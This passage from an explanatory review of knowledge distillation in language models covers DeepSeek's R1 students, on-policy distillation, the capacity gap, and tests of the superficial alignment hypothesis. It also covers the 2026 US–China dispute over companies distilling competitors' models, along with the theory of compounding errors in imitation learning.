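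The students learned from about 800,000 examples. For about 600,000, DeepSeek took a partly trained version of R1, sampled several answers to each reasoning problem and kept only the correct ones. It also removed traces that mixed languages or were hard to read. The other 200,000 covered writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks, and came largely from the data for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek then fine-tuned each student on this text, with no reinforcement learning afterwards. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that distilling R1 requires around 4 billion tokens of text. That is about 5,000 tokens per example, and 27 times as much text as the largest training set in the Berkeley study contained.

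The table shows the scores Epoch AI lists for the students built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. Where there are two numbers, the first is the starting model's score from the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). MATH is a set of competition problems, mostly easier than AIME's, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH | Gap closed | GPQA | Gap closed |
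|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student, 32 billion parameters | 72.6 | 57.7 → 94.3 | 92% | 48.0 → 62.1 | 60% |
| Student, 14 billion | 69.7 | 55.6 → 93.9 | 92% | 32.8 → 59.1 | 68% |
| Student, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | | 49.1 | |
| Student, 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | | 33.8 | |
| R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | | 71.5 | |

The two smaller students started from versions of Qwen2.5 that Alibaba had already specialised for mathematics, so the general models' scores would be a misleading baseline for them. The percentages for the larger students are approximate, because Alibaba and DeepSeek tested their models under different conditions. They also somewhat overstate R1's contribution, because the starting models came straight from pretraining and ordinary instruction training would have raised their scores too.

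The Qwen report gives no AIME scores for the starting models, but this barely affects the estimate for the largest student. Distillation closed 91% of the gap with its teacher if the starting model solved no problems, and 89% if it solved 15.6% of them, as DeepSeek's much larger base model did before reinforcement learning. For the smallest student, the same two assumptions give 36% and 21%.

A model can't get the right whole number on an AIME problem just by sounding fluent, so the larger students clearly solved problems that the Berkeley students could not have answered through style alone. The gains were uneven, though. The 1.5-billion-parameter student scored about 10 points lower than the 32-billion-parameter student on MATH and 28 points lower on GPQA, where it did only 9 points better than random guessing. GPQA requires scientific knowledge as well as method, so the larger drop there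 fits the argument that methods recur across training examples and facts mostly don't. But the smallest student also scored 44 points lower on AIME, so a small model has trouble with long, hard problems even when they require few facts.

DeepSeek also tried training a small model directly with the kind of reinforcement learning it had used for R1. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) notes that the distilled versions did better. The small model could evidently follow methods it had not found by trial and error.

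### On-policy distillation

The R1 students learned from a fixed set of texts. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text, and each token gets a score of log(q / π), where q is the teacher's probability for that token and π is the student's. The student writes new answers after every update, so the scores apply to its current mistakes.

A simple identity connects these scores to the reverse KL divergence. Averaged over answers y that the student samples,

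E [ Σₜ log( q(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) / π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ) ] = −D( π(· | x) ‖ q(· | x) )

Raising the average total score therefore lowers the divergence between the two models' distributions over whole answers.

Suppose a student has to multiply 12 by 15 and writes "170". The student gave that token a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.01, so the token scores about −4.1. The student then ends the sentence with a full stop, to which it gave 0.9. The teacher gives the full stop only 0.3, because it would probably have gone on to check the answer, so the full stop scores about −1.1. Training makes the student less likely to write 170, and less likely to end the sentence there if it does. Imitation would rarely teach the student how to continue after writing 170, since the teacher rarely writes it. Reasoning traces do contain some corrections, but they correct the teacher's mistakes,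 which may differ from the student's.

Reverse KL also suits a student too small to copy everything its teacher does. For example, a teacher might use three methods equally often when its student can manage only one. If the student always uses that method, the reverse KL is log 3, or about 1.1, but the forward KL is infinite because the student gives no probability to the other two. Imitation, which minimises forward KL, would push the student to attempt all three.

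Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own answers, but it gives much less feedback. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a single reward conveys a fixed amount of information per attempt, while the amount conveyed by token scores grows with the length of the answer. The difference matters most on hard problems. DeepSeek's algorithm compares the reward for each of 16 attempts with the group's average, so if all 16 fail, the model learns nothing about how to solve the problem, whereas a teacher can still score every token of the failed attempts. A model with a 5% chance of success on each attempt has a 44% chance of failing all 16, and one with a 1% chance of success has an 85% chance.

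Alibaba's Qwen team compared the methods on an 8-billion-parameter student. Imitation, also called off-policy distillation, brought its AIME 2024 score to 55.0%. Reinforcement learning then raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours (hours of work by one AI chip). On-policy distillation from the same starting point raised it to 74.4% in 1,800 hours. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, distilling the teacher's probabilities also increased the share of problems that small students solved at least once in 64 attempts.

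The 6.8-point lead over reinforcement learning amounts to about two of the 30 AIME problems, so the tenfold saving in compute is the more striking result. But the 1,800 hours exclude the training of the teacher, which itself went through reinforcement learning. The saving therefore applies to passing on an ability that a teacher has already developed.

*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) outlines a similar experiment that Thinking Machines, an American AI company, described in October 2025. The student was Qwen3-8B-Base, straight from pretraining, and the main teacher was the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3. After imitation training on 400,000 prompts, the student scored 60% on AIME 2024. The company estimated that reaching 70% by imitation would take about 2 million prompts. On-policy distillation reached 70% in about 150 training steps, for between a ninth and a thirtieth of the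 estimated cost. The smaller saving applies if the imitation data already exists, and the larger one if the developer has to pay for it. Both savings depend on an extrapolation, because the company didn't train a student on 2 million prompts.

Thinking Machines also fine-tuned the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 on text the model itself had written, and it still got worse. Because the teacher and student were the same model, a weak teacher can't explain the decline. A fixed sample never exactly matches a model's full distribution, so training on one can gradually move the model away from its starting point.

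On-policy training can also go wrong. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) describes using an 8-billion-parameter teacher to train a 0.6-billion-parameter student on logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Under ordinary on-policy distillation, the student improved, collapsed midway through training, and then recovered without reaching the teacher's level. With a modified method, the student avoided the collapse and surpassed its teacher. On AIME 2024, the modified method raised a 1.7-billion-parameter student's score from 10% to over 41% within 150 updates, compared with about 25% for reinforcement learning at the same point.

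By mid-2026 many developers were using on-policy distillation to combine abilities as well as to shrink models. As *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* explains, skills gained in one round of reinforcement learning tend to fade during the next. Developers therefore train a separate expert for each field, such as mathematics or coding, and distil them all into a single student. These teachers are usually the same size as the student and come from the same starting model. They differ from the student mainly in the skills that reinforcement learning has added, so the practice makes sense only if distillation can transfer those skills.

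### Limits set by the student's size

A smaller student usually ends up less capable, as the R1 results show. A small student may also learn less from a much stronger teacher than from a weaker one, an effect called the capacity gap. The stronger teacher's reasoning may be too long or too complicated for the student to reproduce. If the effect were general, a developer would have to find a teacher of the right strength for each student.

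Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, found that earlier work on this effect was flawed because it compared distilled students with one another but not with their starting models. They repeated one such study with Qwen2.5 students of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, trained on teachers' solutions to problems in the MATH training set. In most cases the students did worse on mathematics benchmarks after distillation than before it, so the earlier comparison had mostly measured which teacher lowered students' scores less.

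Worked solutions and a stronger teacher are evidently not enough by themselves, even on a supported task, which limits what can be concluded from the R1 students. The two projects differed in several ways. Kajitsuka and colleagues used the MATH training set, which has 7,500 problems, less than a hundredth of the number of examples that DeepSeek used. They also started from models that Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions and solve problems, and most of their teachers were ordinary chat models, much weaker than R1. They do not establish the cause, but they found some signs that heavier training did more harm.

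For a fairer test of the capacity gap, they chose 15 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard on which the teachers beat the students by more than 30 points on average. Most students now improved. On the tasks where distillation worked consistently, they compared a 14-billion-parameter teacher with a 72-billion-parameter one and found signs of a capacity gap on 8 of 11. They found such signs on only 2 of 10 tasks when they compared a teacher that reasons briefly with one that reasons at length. When one teacher was much more accurate than the other, its students did as well or better.

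The stronger teachers helped mainly because they solved more problems and so provided more correct examples. When Kajitsuka and colleagues restricted the data to problems that both teachers had solved, most of this advantage disappeared. Most of these results come from single training runs and small test sets, so the counts for individual tasks are rough. The results suggest that a developer should first check whether distillation helps at all, and then choose the better teacher if the difference is large.

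How small a student can be also depends on how much it has to learn. The student that outperformed its teacher on knights-and-knaves puzzles had less than a tenth of the teacher's parameters, but it only had to learn that one kind of puzzle. Epoch AI would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could match the teacher's full range of abilities.

### The dispute over how much frontier developers gain

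In the experiments above, the developers could use a teacher's full reasoning traces or its probabilities. A company distilling a competitor's model usually gets neither. In 2026, how much such companies gain became a political dispute between the United States and China.

In February, Anthropic reported 16 million exchanges with Claude and attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The two larger campaigns concentrated on coding, the use of software tools and other multi-step tasks. DeepSeek also asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished response and write it out step by step, and Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. The companies clearly thought the data was worth having, but Anthropic did not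 measure how much the data improved their models.

Officials made broader claims. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) covered a White House warning in April. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies accused six Chinese companies and called distillation the "critical core" of their AI development. They said it had greatly shortened development times and reduced costs, but gave no estimate of either effect. The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but those two models came out in August and September 2025, so at most they could have helped with later versions. Stan's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese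 AI firms* (2026) reported that the Chinese embassy denied the accusations and the six companies did not respond.

Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open Olmo 3 models, tried to judge the benefit of distillation by the quantity of data. He estimated in Interconnects that Moonshot and MiniMax had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. Olmo 3's fine-tuning data came to about 20 billion tokens, so he considered their haul enough to make a meaningful difference, but he expected DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to have a negligible effect. He added that quantity is a crude guide because researchers have often seen a teacher's outputs make a student unexpectedly worse.

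The sharpest disagreement was over Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, said Moonshot had used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to develop it, and the agencies later repeated the claim. Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* quotes Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, who pointed out that Fable 5 came out on July 1 and K3 on July 15, and joked that training a new frontier model in 15 days would be a world record.

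Xia's dates leave out Fable 5's first release, which was on June 9 according to Anthropic's announcement. Lawfare reported that an export-control order forced Anthropic to withdraw its most advanced models from June 12 to July 1. Moonshot could therefore have had a few more days of access than Xia counted, which might be enough for a late round of fine-tuning but not for pretraining or long reinforcement learning. Researchers told Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, that evidence for the accusation was lacking, and some pointed to K3's technical innovations. In MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*, Florian Brand of the AI company Prime Intellect called the concerns largely overblown because distillation is only a small part of training. American companies also use distillation. Thinking Machines, for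 example, fine-tuned its Inkling model partly on outputs from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

Lambert also thought Fable 5 had probably contributed nothing to K3. In *How distillation is used today*, he describes a teacher's text as a way to seed behaviour. A developer might collect about a million prompts with good answers, including the reasoning, and fine-tune the student on them so that it starts to work in the right way. This helps most when a company enters a field where it is far behind, such as research-level physics. The developer must then generate and filter more data and train the model at length with reinforcement learning, which requires the model to write its own attempts. As companies spend more on that stage, Lambert argues, the teacher's text accounts for less of the final performance. Developers of open models have also struggled to improve their results by switching to stronger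 teachers, and sometimes a smaller teacher works better.

On this account, the R1 students were an early, favourable case. They started from models with little training in long reasoning, so one round of imitation could make a large difference. A company that already has a strong reasoning model has less to gain from the same data. The Qwen3 comparison supports this account, since the student still had 19 points to gain on AIME after it finished learning from the teacher's text.

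Epoch AI has made the most explicit attempt to express the benefit as a reduction in computing power. On GPQA, the R1 students matched models that had used several times as much pretraining compute, and on MATH they matched models that had used at least a hundred times as much. These figures differ too much for either to be a good guide to general ability, so Epoch AI also looked at broader evidence. Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its method. OpenAI's small models seem to have several times fewer parameters than the larger models they derive from, and human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, though such votes may reflect style as well as competence.

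From this evidence, Epoch AI tentatively concluded that distillation can reduce the compute needed for broad ability several-fold, but doubted that this would make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch AI also warned that distilled models may be tuned to particular benchmarks and do less well elsewhere. It noted that OpenAI's small models often do worse on tasks that require recalling a lot of knowledge.

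## The view that a copied form brings out ability the student already had

DeepSeek trained its R1 students on 800,000 examples, but other researchers have produced large gains on the same tests with about a thousand. A thousand examples can hardly contain all the mathematics that competition problems require. One explanation is that the student already had the ability from pretraining, and the examples taught it a form in which to use that ability. If so, a student can score higher by copying the teacher's style, without gaining any new knowledge.

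A model that has only been pretrained often performs below its ability. When given a question, it may repeat the question, make up more questions or add background, because its training text included examples of each. Its test score then reflects how it responds as well as what it knows.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave the idea its best-known form, the superficial alignment hypothesis. By alignment they meant the training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. They proposed that a model gains nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment only teaches it which of the formats it has already seen to use when answering people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough to align a model.

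"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" describes fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 prompts and answers, about 750,000 tokens. Most came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, and the researchers wrote 200 themselves. The prompts varied widely, but the answers had a uniform, helpful style. People wrote the answers, so this wasn't distillation, but the hypothesis applies equally to a teacher's text.

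Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers with other models' answers to 300 prompts. They rated LIMA's answer at least as good in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Claude, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with an OpenAI model trained on human feedback. They also tended to prefer LIMA to a LLaMA model of the same size trained on 52,000 answers from an OpenAI model. As in the Berkeley study, the percentages include ties and measure preference rather than accuracy. They would be much the same if the 1,000 examples had improved only the model's style.

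In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) looked for more direct evidence by checking how highly the starting model ranked each token of a fine-tuned model's answer, the kind of comparison Ghosh and colleagues later used. For Llama 2 and its chat version, the starting model ranked the token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. The remaining tokens were mostly matters of style or caution, such as "However" and "cannot", while facts mostly appeared where the two models' predictions matched. Vicuna, a student of ChatGPT, showed a similar pattern.

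This method makes the models look more alike than they are, because the starting model always continued text that the fine-tuned model had begun. In a 200-token answer, 7.8% of the tokens is about 16, and any one of them can change what follows. This is consistent with the hypothesis that a few words of form can lead a model to its knowledge. But in a calculation, a single changed digit can determine whether the answer is right, so a low share of changed tokens is weaker evidence about reasoning.

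Lin and colleagues also supplied the form without any training, by putting instructions and three fixed examples in ChatGPT's style before each question. With this prompt, strong base models matched or beat their fine-tuned counterparts on ratings of qualities such as helpfulness, clarity and factuality.

Both studies tested chat models that answered without long reasoning, and newer evidence comes mainly from students of reasoning models. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) reviewed the earlier work and reported that reasoning ability may be less superficial than that work suggested.

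### Changing the content or the order of reasoning traces

If a student model learns a form from reasoning traces, errors in their content should do little harm. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, tested this with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions. They first fine-tuned it on 17,000 traces from R1. Its score rose from 16.7% to 56.7% on AIME 2024 and from 48.9% to 57.0% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, scored 44.6% and 59.1%.

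LoRA worked about as well as full fine-tuning while training fewer than 5% as many parameters. Ghosh and colleagues had suggested that LoRA teaches a model little more than how to begin a response and which stylistic words to use. Li and colleagues concluded that long reasoning may depend more on learning structured patterns than on gaining deep knowledge.

For the main experiment, they took 4,618 correct mathematics traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, another reasoning model from Alibaba, and damaged them in different ways. To alter the content, they replaced digits with random ones, removed sentences containing words such as "wait" and "but", or used traces that ended in a wrong answer. To alter the structure, they shuffled the steps, deleted them, or replaced them with steps from other problems, but left the final written solution intact.

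The table shows the results in per cent. The average covers AIME 2024 and three other sets of competition mathematics. The last column shows how much of the 9.6-point average gain from undamaged traces remained.

| Training traces | AIME 2024 | Average | Gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 16.7 | 56.7 | |
| Correct and undamaged | 40.0 | 66.3 | 100% |
| Wrong final answers | 30.0 | 63.1 | 67% |
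| 50% of digits random | 36.7 | 64.2 | 78% |
| 70% of digits random | 30.0 | 62.0 | 55% |
| All digits random | 0.0 | 2.7 | below zero |
| All "wait" and "but" sentences removed | 33.3 | 63.0 | 66% |
| 33% of steps shuffled | 33.3 | 62.3 | 58% |
| 67% of steps shuffled | 26.7 | 57.2 | 5% |
| All steps shuffled | 23.3 | 56.1 | below zero |
| 33% of steps deleted | 23.3 | 62.3 | 58% |
| 67% of steps deleted | 26.7 | 53.5 | below zero |
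| All steps deleted | 13.3 | 49.5 | below zero |
| 67% of steps replaced | 20.0 | 52.0 | below zero |

If the student had learned its arithmetic from the traces, random digits should have taught it false arithmetic. It kept more than half its gain even when 70% of the digits were random, so it must have relied on arithmetic it already knew. Shuffling two-thirds of the steps removed almost the whole gain, even though the wording of each step stayed the same. The useful part of a trace was apparently the way each step followed from the last, as in trying an approach, checking it and going back if it failed. This is consistent with the student learning the individual steps in pretraining and how to organise them through distillation.

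Copying the vocabulary of reasoning was not enough to raise the student's scores. After training on shuffled traces, the student began over 92% of its answers with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider. After training on traces with two-thirds of the steps deleted, it scored lower than the starting model, although it used such words 45 times as often and wrote nine times as much.

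Li and colleagues understate the effect of content by calling it minimal. Wrong answers lowered the average by only 3.2 points, but that was a third of the gain. Small differences are also unreliable, since one AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, and removing 20% of the "wait" and "but" sentences appeared to do more harm than removing 50%. A trace that ends in a wrong answer may contain many correct steps.

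The collapse with fully random digits shows that content matters once enough of it is corrupted. If 70% of digits are replaced at random, the correct digit still appears about 37% of the time (the untouched 30%, plus a tenth of the other 70%), and each wrong digit appears about 7% of the time. A student that picks the most likely digit would still be right. When every digit is random, all ten are equally likely, so the traces no longer favour the correct one.

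There is also a dispute about whether to call what the student learned style or competence. Knowing when to check a result or abandon an approach is part of mathematical competence, so these results could also support the view that distillation transfers real competence. The experiment separates facts and calculations from procedure, which is not the same as separating competence from style.

Correct content in a different form did not help. When Li and colleagues trained the student on short worked solutions instead of long traces, its AIME score fell from 16.7% to 13.3%, and its score on MATH-500, a selection of problems from MATH, fell from 84.8% to 70.4%. This may help explain why many of the student models in Kajitsuka and colleagues' study got worse after training on their teachers' solutions.

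### Large gains from 920 examples

Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, used even less data. They collected the 920 AIME problems set from 1983 to 2023, had R1 write one answer to each, and kept all the answers, 85.4% of which were correct. Their student was Qwen2.5-32B straight from pretraining. They compared the trained student with three models that other groups had trained from the same base model by reinforcement learning on 8,000 to 57,000 problems. Scores are percentages, and HMMT is a hard high-school mathematics competition.

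| Test | Starting model | Student | Best reinforcement-learning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 16.8 | 61.2 | 50.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 8.3 | 50.0 | 33.3 |
| HMMT, February 2025 | 1.9 | 34.6 | 20.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | 34.9 | 60.0 | 57.7 |
| MATH-500 | 70.1 | 93.8 | 90.7 |

DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student started from the same model and scored 72.6% on AIME 2024. The 920 examples produced about 80% of that student's gain with roughly a thousandth of the data, although the two groups may have tested their models differently. AIME was a supported task for this student, but GPQA, which covers science, was not.

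The starting model worked through problems in a fixed series of steps and rarely expressed doubt. After distillation, it often used connectives such as "but" and "alternatively" and phrases addressed to itself, such as "wait", "maybe" and "hold on", much as R1 does. The models trained with reinforcement learning mostly kept the starting model's style.

To test whether these words mattered, Hu and colleagues stopped the student from producing the most distinctive ones. Its AIME 2024 score fell from 61.2% to 50.3%, but its MATH-500 score fell by only 2.1 points. The student sometimes avoided the banned words by questioning its work in Chinese. By GPT-4o's count, it changed approach 4.4 times per answer on AIME 2024, down from 7.9 but still more often than the reinforcement-learning models. The student had evidently learned a habit of reconsidering its work that did not depend on particular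 words. The 2026 version of the study, *Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?*, also attributes the gains to this more flexible reasoning.

### Accuracy keeps rising after style has settled

If fine-tuning taught only a form, accuracy should stop improving once the student had learned it. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, found that it doesn't. They fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that require combining several facts. Accuracy P rose with the number of examples D roughly as a power law:

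P ∝ D^(1/b)

If 1/b were 0.2, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by about 1.6. A power law can't continue indefinitely because accuracy can't exceed 100%.

The researchers then had GPT-4o sort the models' wrong answers by type of error. Formatting errors had largely stopped falling after 100 examples, but reasoning errors kept falling with more data, so someone who looked only at presentation would have wrongly thought training was complete at that point.

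They also compared two versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, one fine-tuned on LIMA's 1,000 examples and the other on 1,000 school math problems from GSM8K. The LIMA version got 14.7% of GSM8K's test problems right, and the other got 46.5%. But GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the LIMA version's answers 84.4% of the time. LIMA's original evidence consisted of such preferences, so it can't show that 1,000 general examples bring out a model's mathematical ability.

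Rising accuracy could still come from existing ability if the student is learning to use it more reliably. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) provide evidence for this in *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning*. They sorted the 30 problems of AIME 2024 into four levels of difficulty and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on different numbers of R1 traces. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The last row shows a public model that other developers built from the same starting model.

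| R1 traces | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extremely hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9 | 13.8 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| 100 | 40.6 | 8.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 500 | 96.9 | 82.5 | 11.5 | 0.0 |
| 1,000 | 98.4 | 93.4 | 28.4 | 0.8 |
| 5,000 | 100.0 | 91.3 | 47.9 | 0.0 |
| 20,000 | 96.9 | 93.8 | 49.0 | 0.0 |
| About 1 million | 100.0 | 97.5 | 64.6 | 0.0 |

The jump on medium problems is partly due to how the researchers defined them, as problems that models trained on about 1,000 traces usually solved. The subject of the traces made little difference, since students trained only on algebra, logic puzzles or geometry all scored between 51% and 59% on the full test. The form of the teacher's reasoning mattered more. A student trained on answers from Google's Gemini scored 59% on the medium problems, while one trained on R1's answers to the same questions scored 91%.

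Hard problems require more steps, and an error in any of them can spoil the result. If the steps are independent, a student that gets each one right 90% of the time will complete ten steps correctly only 35% of the time, while a student that gets each one right 98% of the time will succeed 82% of the time. A student could therefore learn the form of reasoning from 1,000 traces and still benefit from many more, because they make it more reliable at each step. This explains the results of Raghavendra and colleagues without assuming that the student gained new knowledge, but it requires giving up LIMA's claim that a small set of examples is enough.

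### Recent tests of the hypothesis

Part of the disagreement comes from the vagueness of words such as "capabilities" and "superficial". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced them with a measure of information. They define the complexity of a task T, given a model with parameters θ, as the length of the shortest program that uses the model to reach a target score δ:

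C(T_δ | θ) = min { len(P) : score(P_θ) ≥ δ }

The program P can contain a prompt, compressed training examples or changes to the model's parameters. According to the hypothesis, many tasks are complex without a pretrained model but need only a short program with one. Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program exactly, so the researchers looked for short programs that worked.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues' three pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K before adaptation. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised the largest, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, to 72.2%, and one of about 150 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%. The researchers argue that Raghavendra's results are compatible with the hypothesis in this form, since a good score may require little information even if the best possible score requires a great deal.

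The definition doesn't specify how short a program must be to count as superficial. A short program also doesn't prove that the ability was already there, since the rules of an unfamiliar game can fit into a few kilobytes too. For one smaller model, the researchers reached at most 58.4% by adapting the pretrained version, while the version its developers had trained further reached 82.8%. That further training included GSM8K's training problems.

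*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) defined superficial knowledge more strictly, as only what a model could gain from retraining its final output layer. By that definition, reasoning was not superficial. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that a model may already have an ability that is not accessible from the last layer alone.

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce a reasoning model's behaviour by steering its starting model. They found 5 to 15 kinds of reasoning step, such as checking a result, in each reasoning model, and looked for a change to the starting model's internal activity that would prompt each kind. The starting model then wrote the text, and the reasoning model's activity determined when to apply each change.

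Steering recovered about 76% of the improvement over the starting model for models trained by reinforcement learning, but only 11% on average for DeepSeek's distilled students. It recovered almost nothing for the smallest two students and 15–20% for the largest two. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it already has, while distillation gives it new ones. This is strong evidence against the idea that distillation only brings out existing ability, but it isn't conclusive, because the starting models might have ways of reasoning that such simple steering can't prompt.

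In *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) found both processes in sentences that distilled students wrote on new problems. They compared the probabilities that the teacher, the starting model and the student gave each sentence. They attributed a sentence to the teacher if the teacher gave it a much higher probability than the starting model did. If the teacher and the starting model gave it similar probabilities and the student's was clearly different, usually higher, they called it boosted.

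On average, these two kinds made up more than 70% of the sentences. Boosted sentences were more common in the later parts of correct answers from a student in the LIMO project, which trained on about 800 carefully chosen examples. In DeepSeek's 7- and 8-billion-parameter students, they were more common in wrong answers. Distillation apparently brings out a small model's unhelpful behaviors as well as its useful ones.

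### Problems the starting model solves occasionally

If distillation only brings out existing ability, it should produce large gains only on problems that the starting model already solves in some of many attempts. Suppose the starting model has a probability p of solving a problem on each attempt. Its chance of at least one success in k attempts, known as pass@k when averaged over a set of problems, is

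1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A student that solves a problem in 2% of attempts has a 15% chance of solving it at least once in 8 attempts and a 92% chance in 128. On this view, distillation could make such rare successes reliable, but the student would still fail problems it had no chance of solving before. The view that imitation copies only style predicts little gain on either kind of problem unless the training data covers the task, while the view that distillation transfers real competence allows gains on both.

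Li and colleagues found some support for the prediction. They let each starting model answer many times and counted a problem as solved if any answer was correct. With one attempt, the students did about as well as their starting models with 2 to 16 attempts. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters solved fewer than 10% of one set of olympiad problems even with eight attempts, and it gained little from distillation.

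Results on the extremely hard AIME problems also fit the prediction, since the starting model never solved them and the students almost never did. But R1 solved them only 9% of the time, so the students could learn little about such problems from its traces.

Other results go against the prediction. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared models as the number of attempts at each problem increased. Models trained by reinforcement learning did better than their starting models with one attempt but worse with many, whereas DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter student stayed well ahead of its starting model throughout. *Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning* (2025) also reports that distillation substantially raised pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts.

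These comparisons give the student an advantage because it writes far more per attempt. On HMMT, the student of Hu and colleagues used about 17 times as many tokens per answer as its starting model. The starting model solved 10.0% of the problems at least once in eight attempts. Since each extra attempt adds less than the one before, 17 attempts could have raised that to at most about 21%, well below the student's 34.6% with a single attempt. Extra attempts using the same number of tokens therefore cannot explain the HMMT gain, although the starting model might still occasionally solve the remaining problems if given hundreds or thousands of attempts. On AIME 2024, the same calculation gives the starting model an upper limit of 71%, above the student's 61.2%, so it does not rule out extra attempts as an explanation there.

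## Whether the gains reach tasks outside the training data

All three views of distillation allow a student to improve on tasks covered by its training data, so results on those tasks can't show which view is right. A better test is to move to another field, such as from mathematics to programming, raise the difficulty, or change the wording or rules. Researchers still need to grade answers in a way that ignores presentation, and to compare the student with both its starting model and its teacher. A comparison with the teacher alone can hide a loss, because the starting model may have done better than either.

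A student that copies only its teacher's style should close almost none of the gap with the teacher on tasks outside the training data, and it may get worse at them if its new habits interfere. A student that gains general competence should close about as much of the gap on those tasks as on tasks the data covers. If the student learns a form of answer that brings out ability it already had, it should improve wherever that form is useful, even in another field.

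### How small errors grow

A student trained by imitation has not practised recovering from its own mistakes, so one error can lead to more. Ross and Bagnell worked out how bad this can get in 2010. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the result as

J(student) ≤ J(teacher) + T²ε

J is the expected total loss on a task with T steps, each with a loss between 0 and 1. The student's error rate, ε, is how often it departs from the teacher's choice in situations the teacher would reach. The chance that its first departure comes at any particular step is at most ε. In the worst case, every step from there on goes wrong, which adds a loss of at most T. Summed over the T steps where the first departure could happen, this adds at most T²ε to J.

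In a task of 100 steps, a student that departs from the teacher's path with a probability of 0.001 per step makes an average of 0.1 mistakes if it always recovers at once. If it never recovers, it makes about 4.9, compared with the formula's upper bound of 10. With 200 steps, the averages are 0.2 and 18.8, so doubling the length doubles the mistakes of a student that recovers at once and nearly quadruples those of a student that never recovers.

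Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, in which the student acts, the expert labels the correct choice in each situation the student reached, and the student trains on those labels too. The student's total loss then exceeds the expert's by roughly uTε, where u is the most that one wrong step can add if the expert takes over afterwards. On-policy distillation uses the same idea. It helps most when mistakes are easy to repair, because u can be as large as T when they aren't.

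Growth with the square of the length is a worst case, and Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that imitation can avoid it. They assumed that the student uses the logarithmic loss, as language models do, and that it is able to represent the teacher exactly. For a teacher that always makes the same choice in the same situation, and a student that uses the same parameters at every step, the shortfall in reward is then at most about

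R × log|Π| / n

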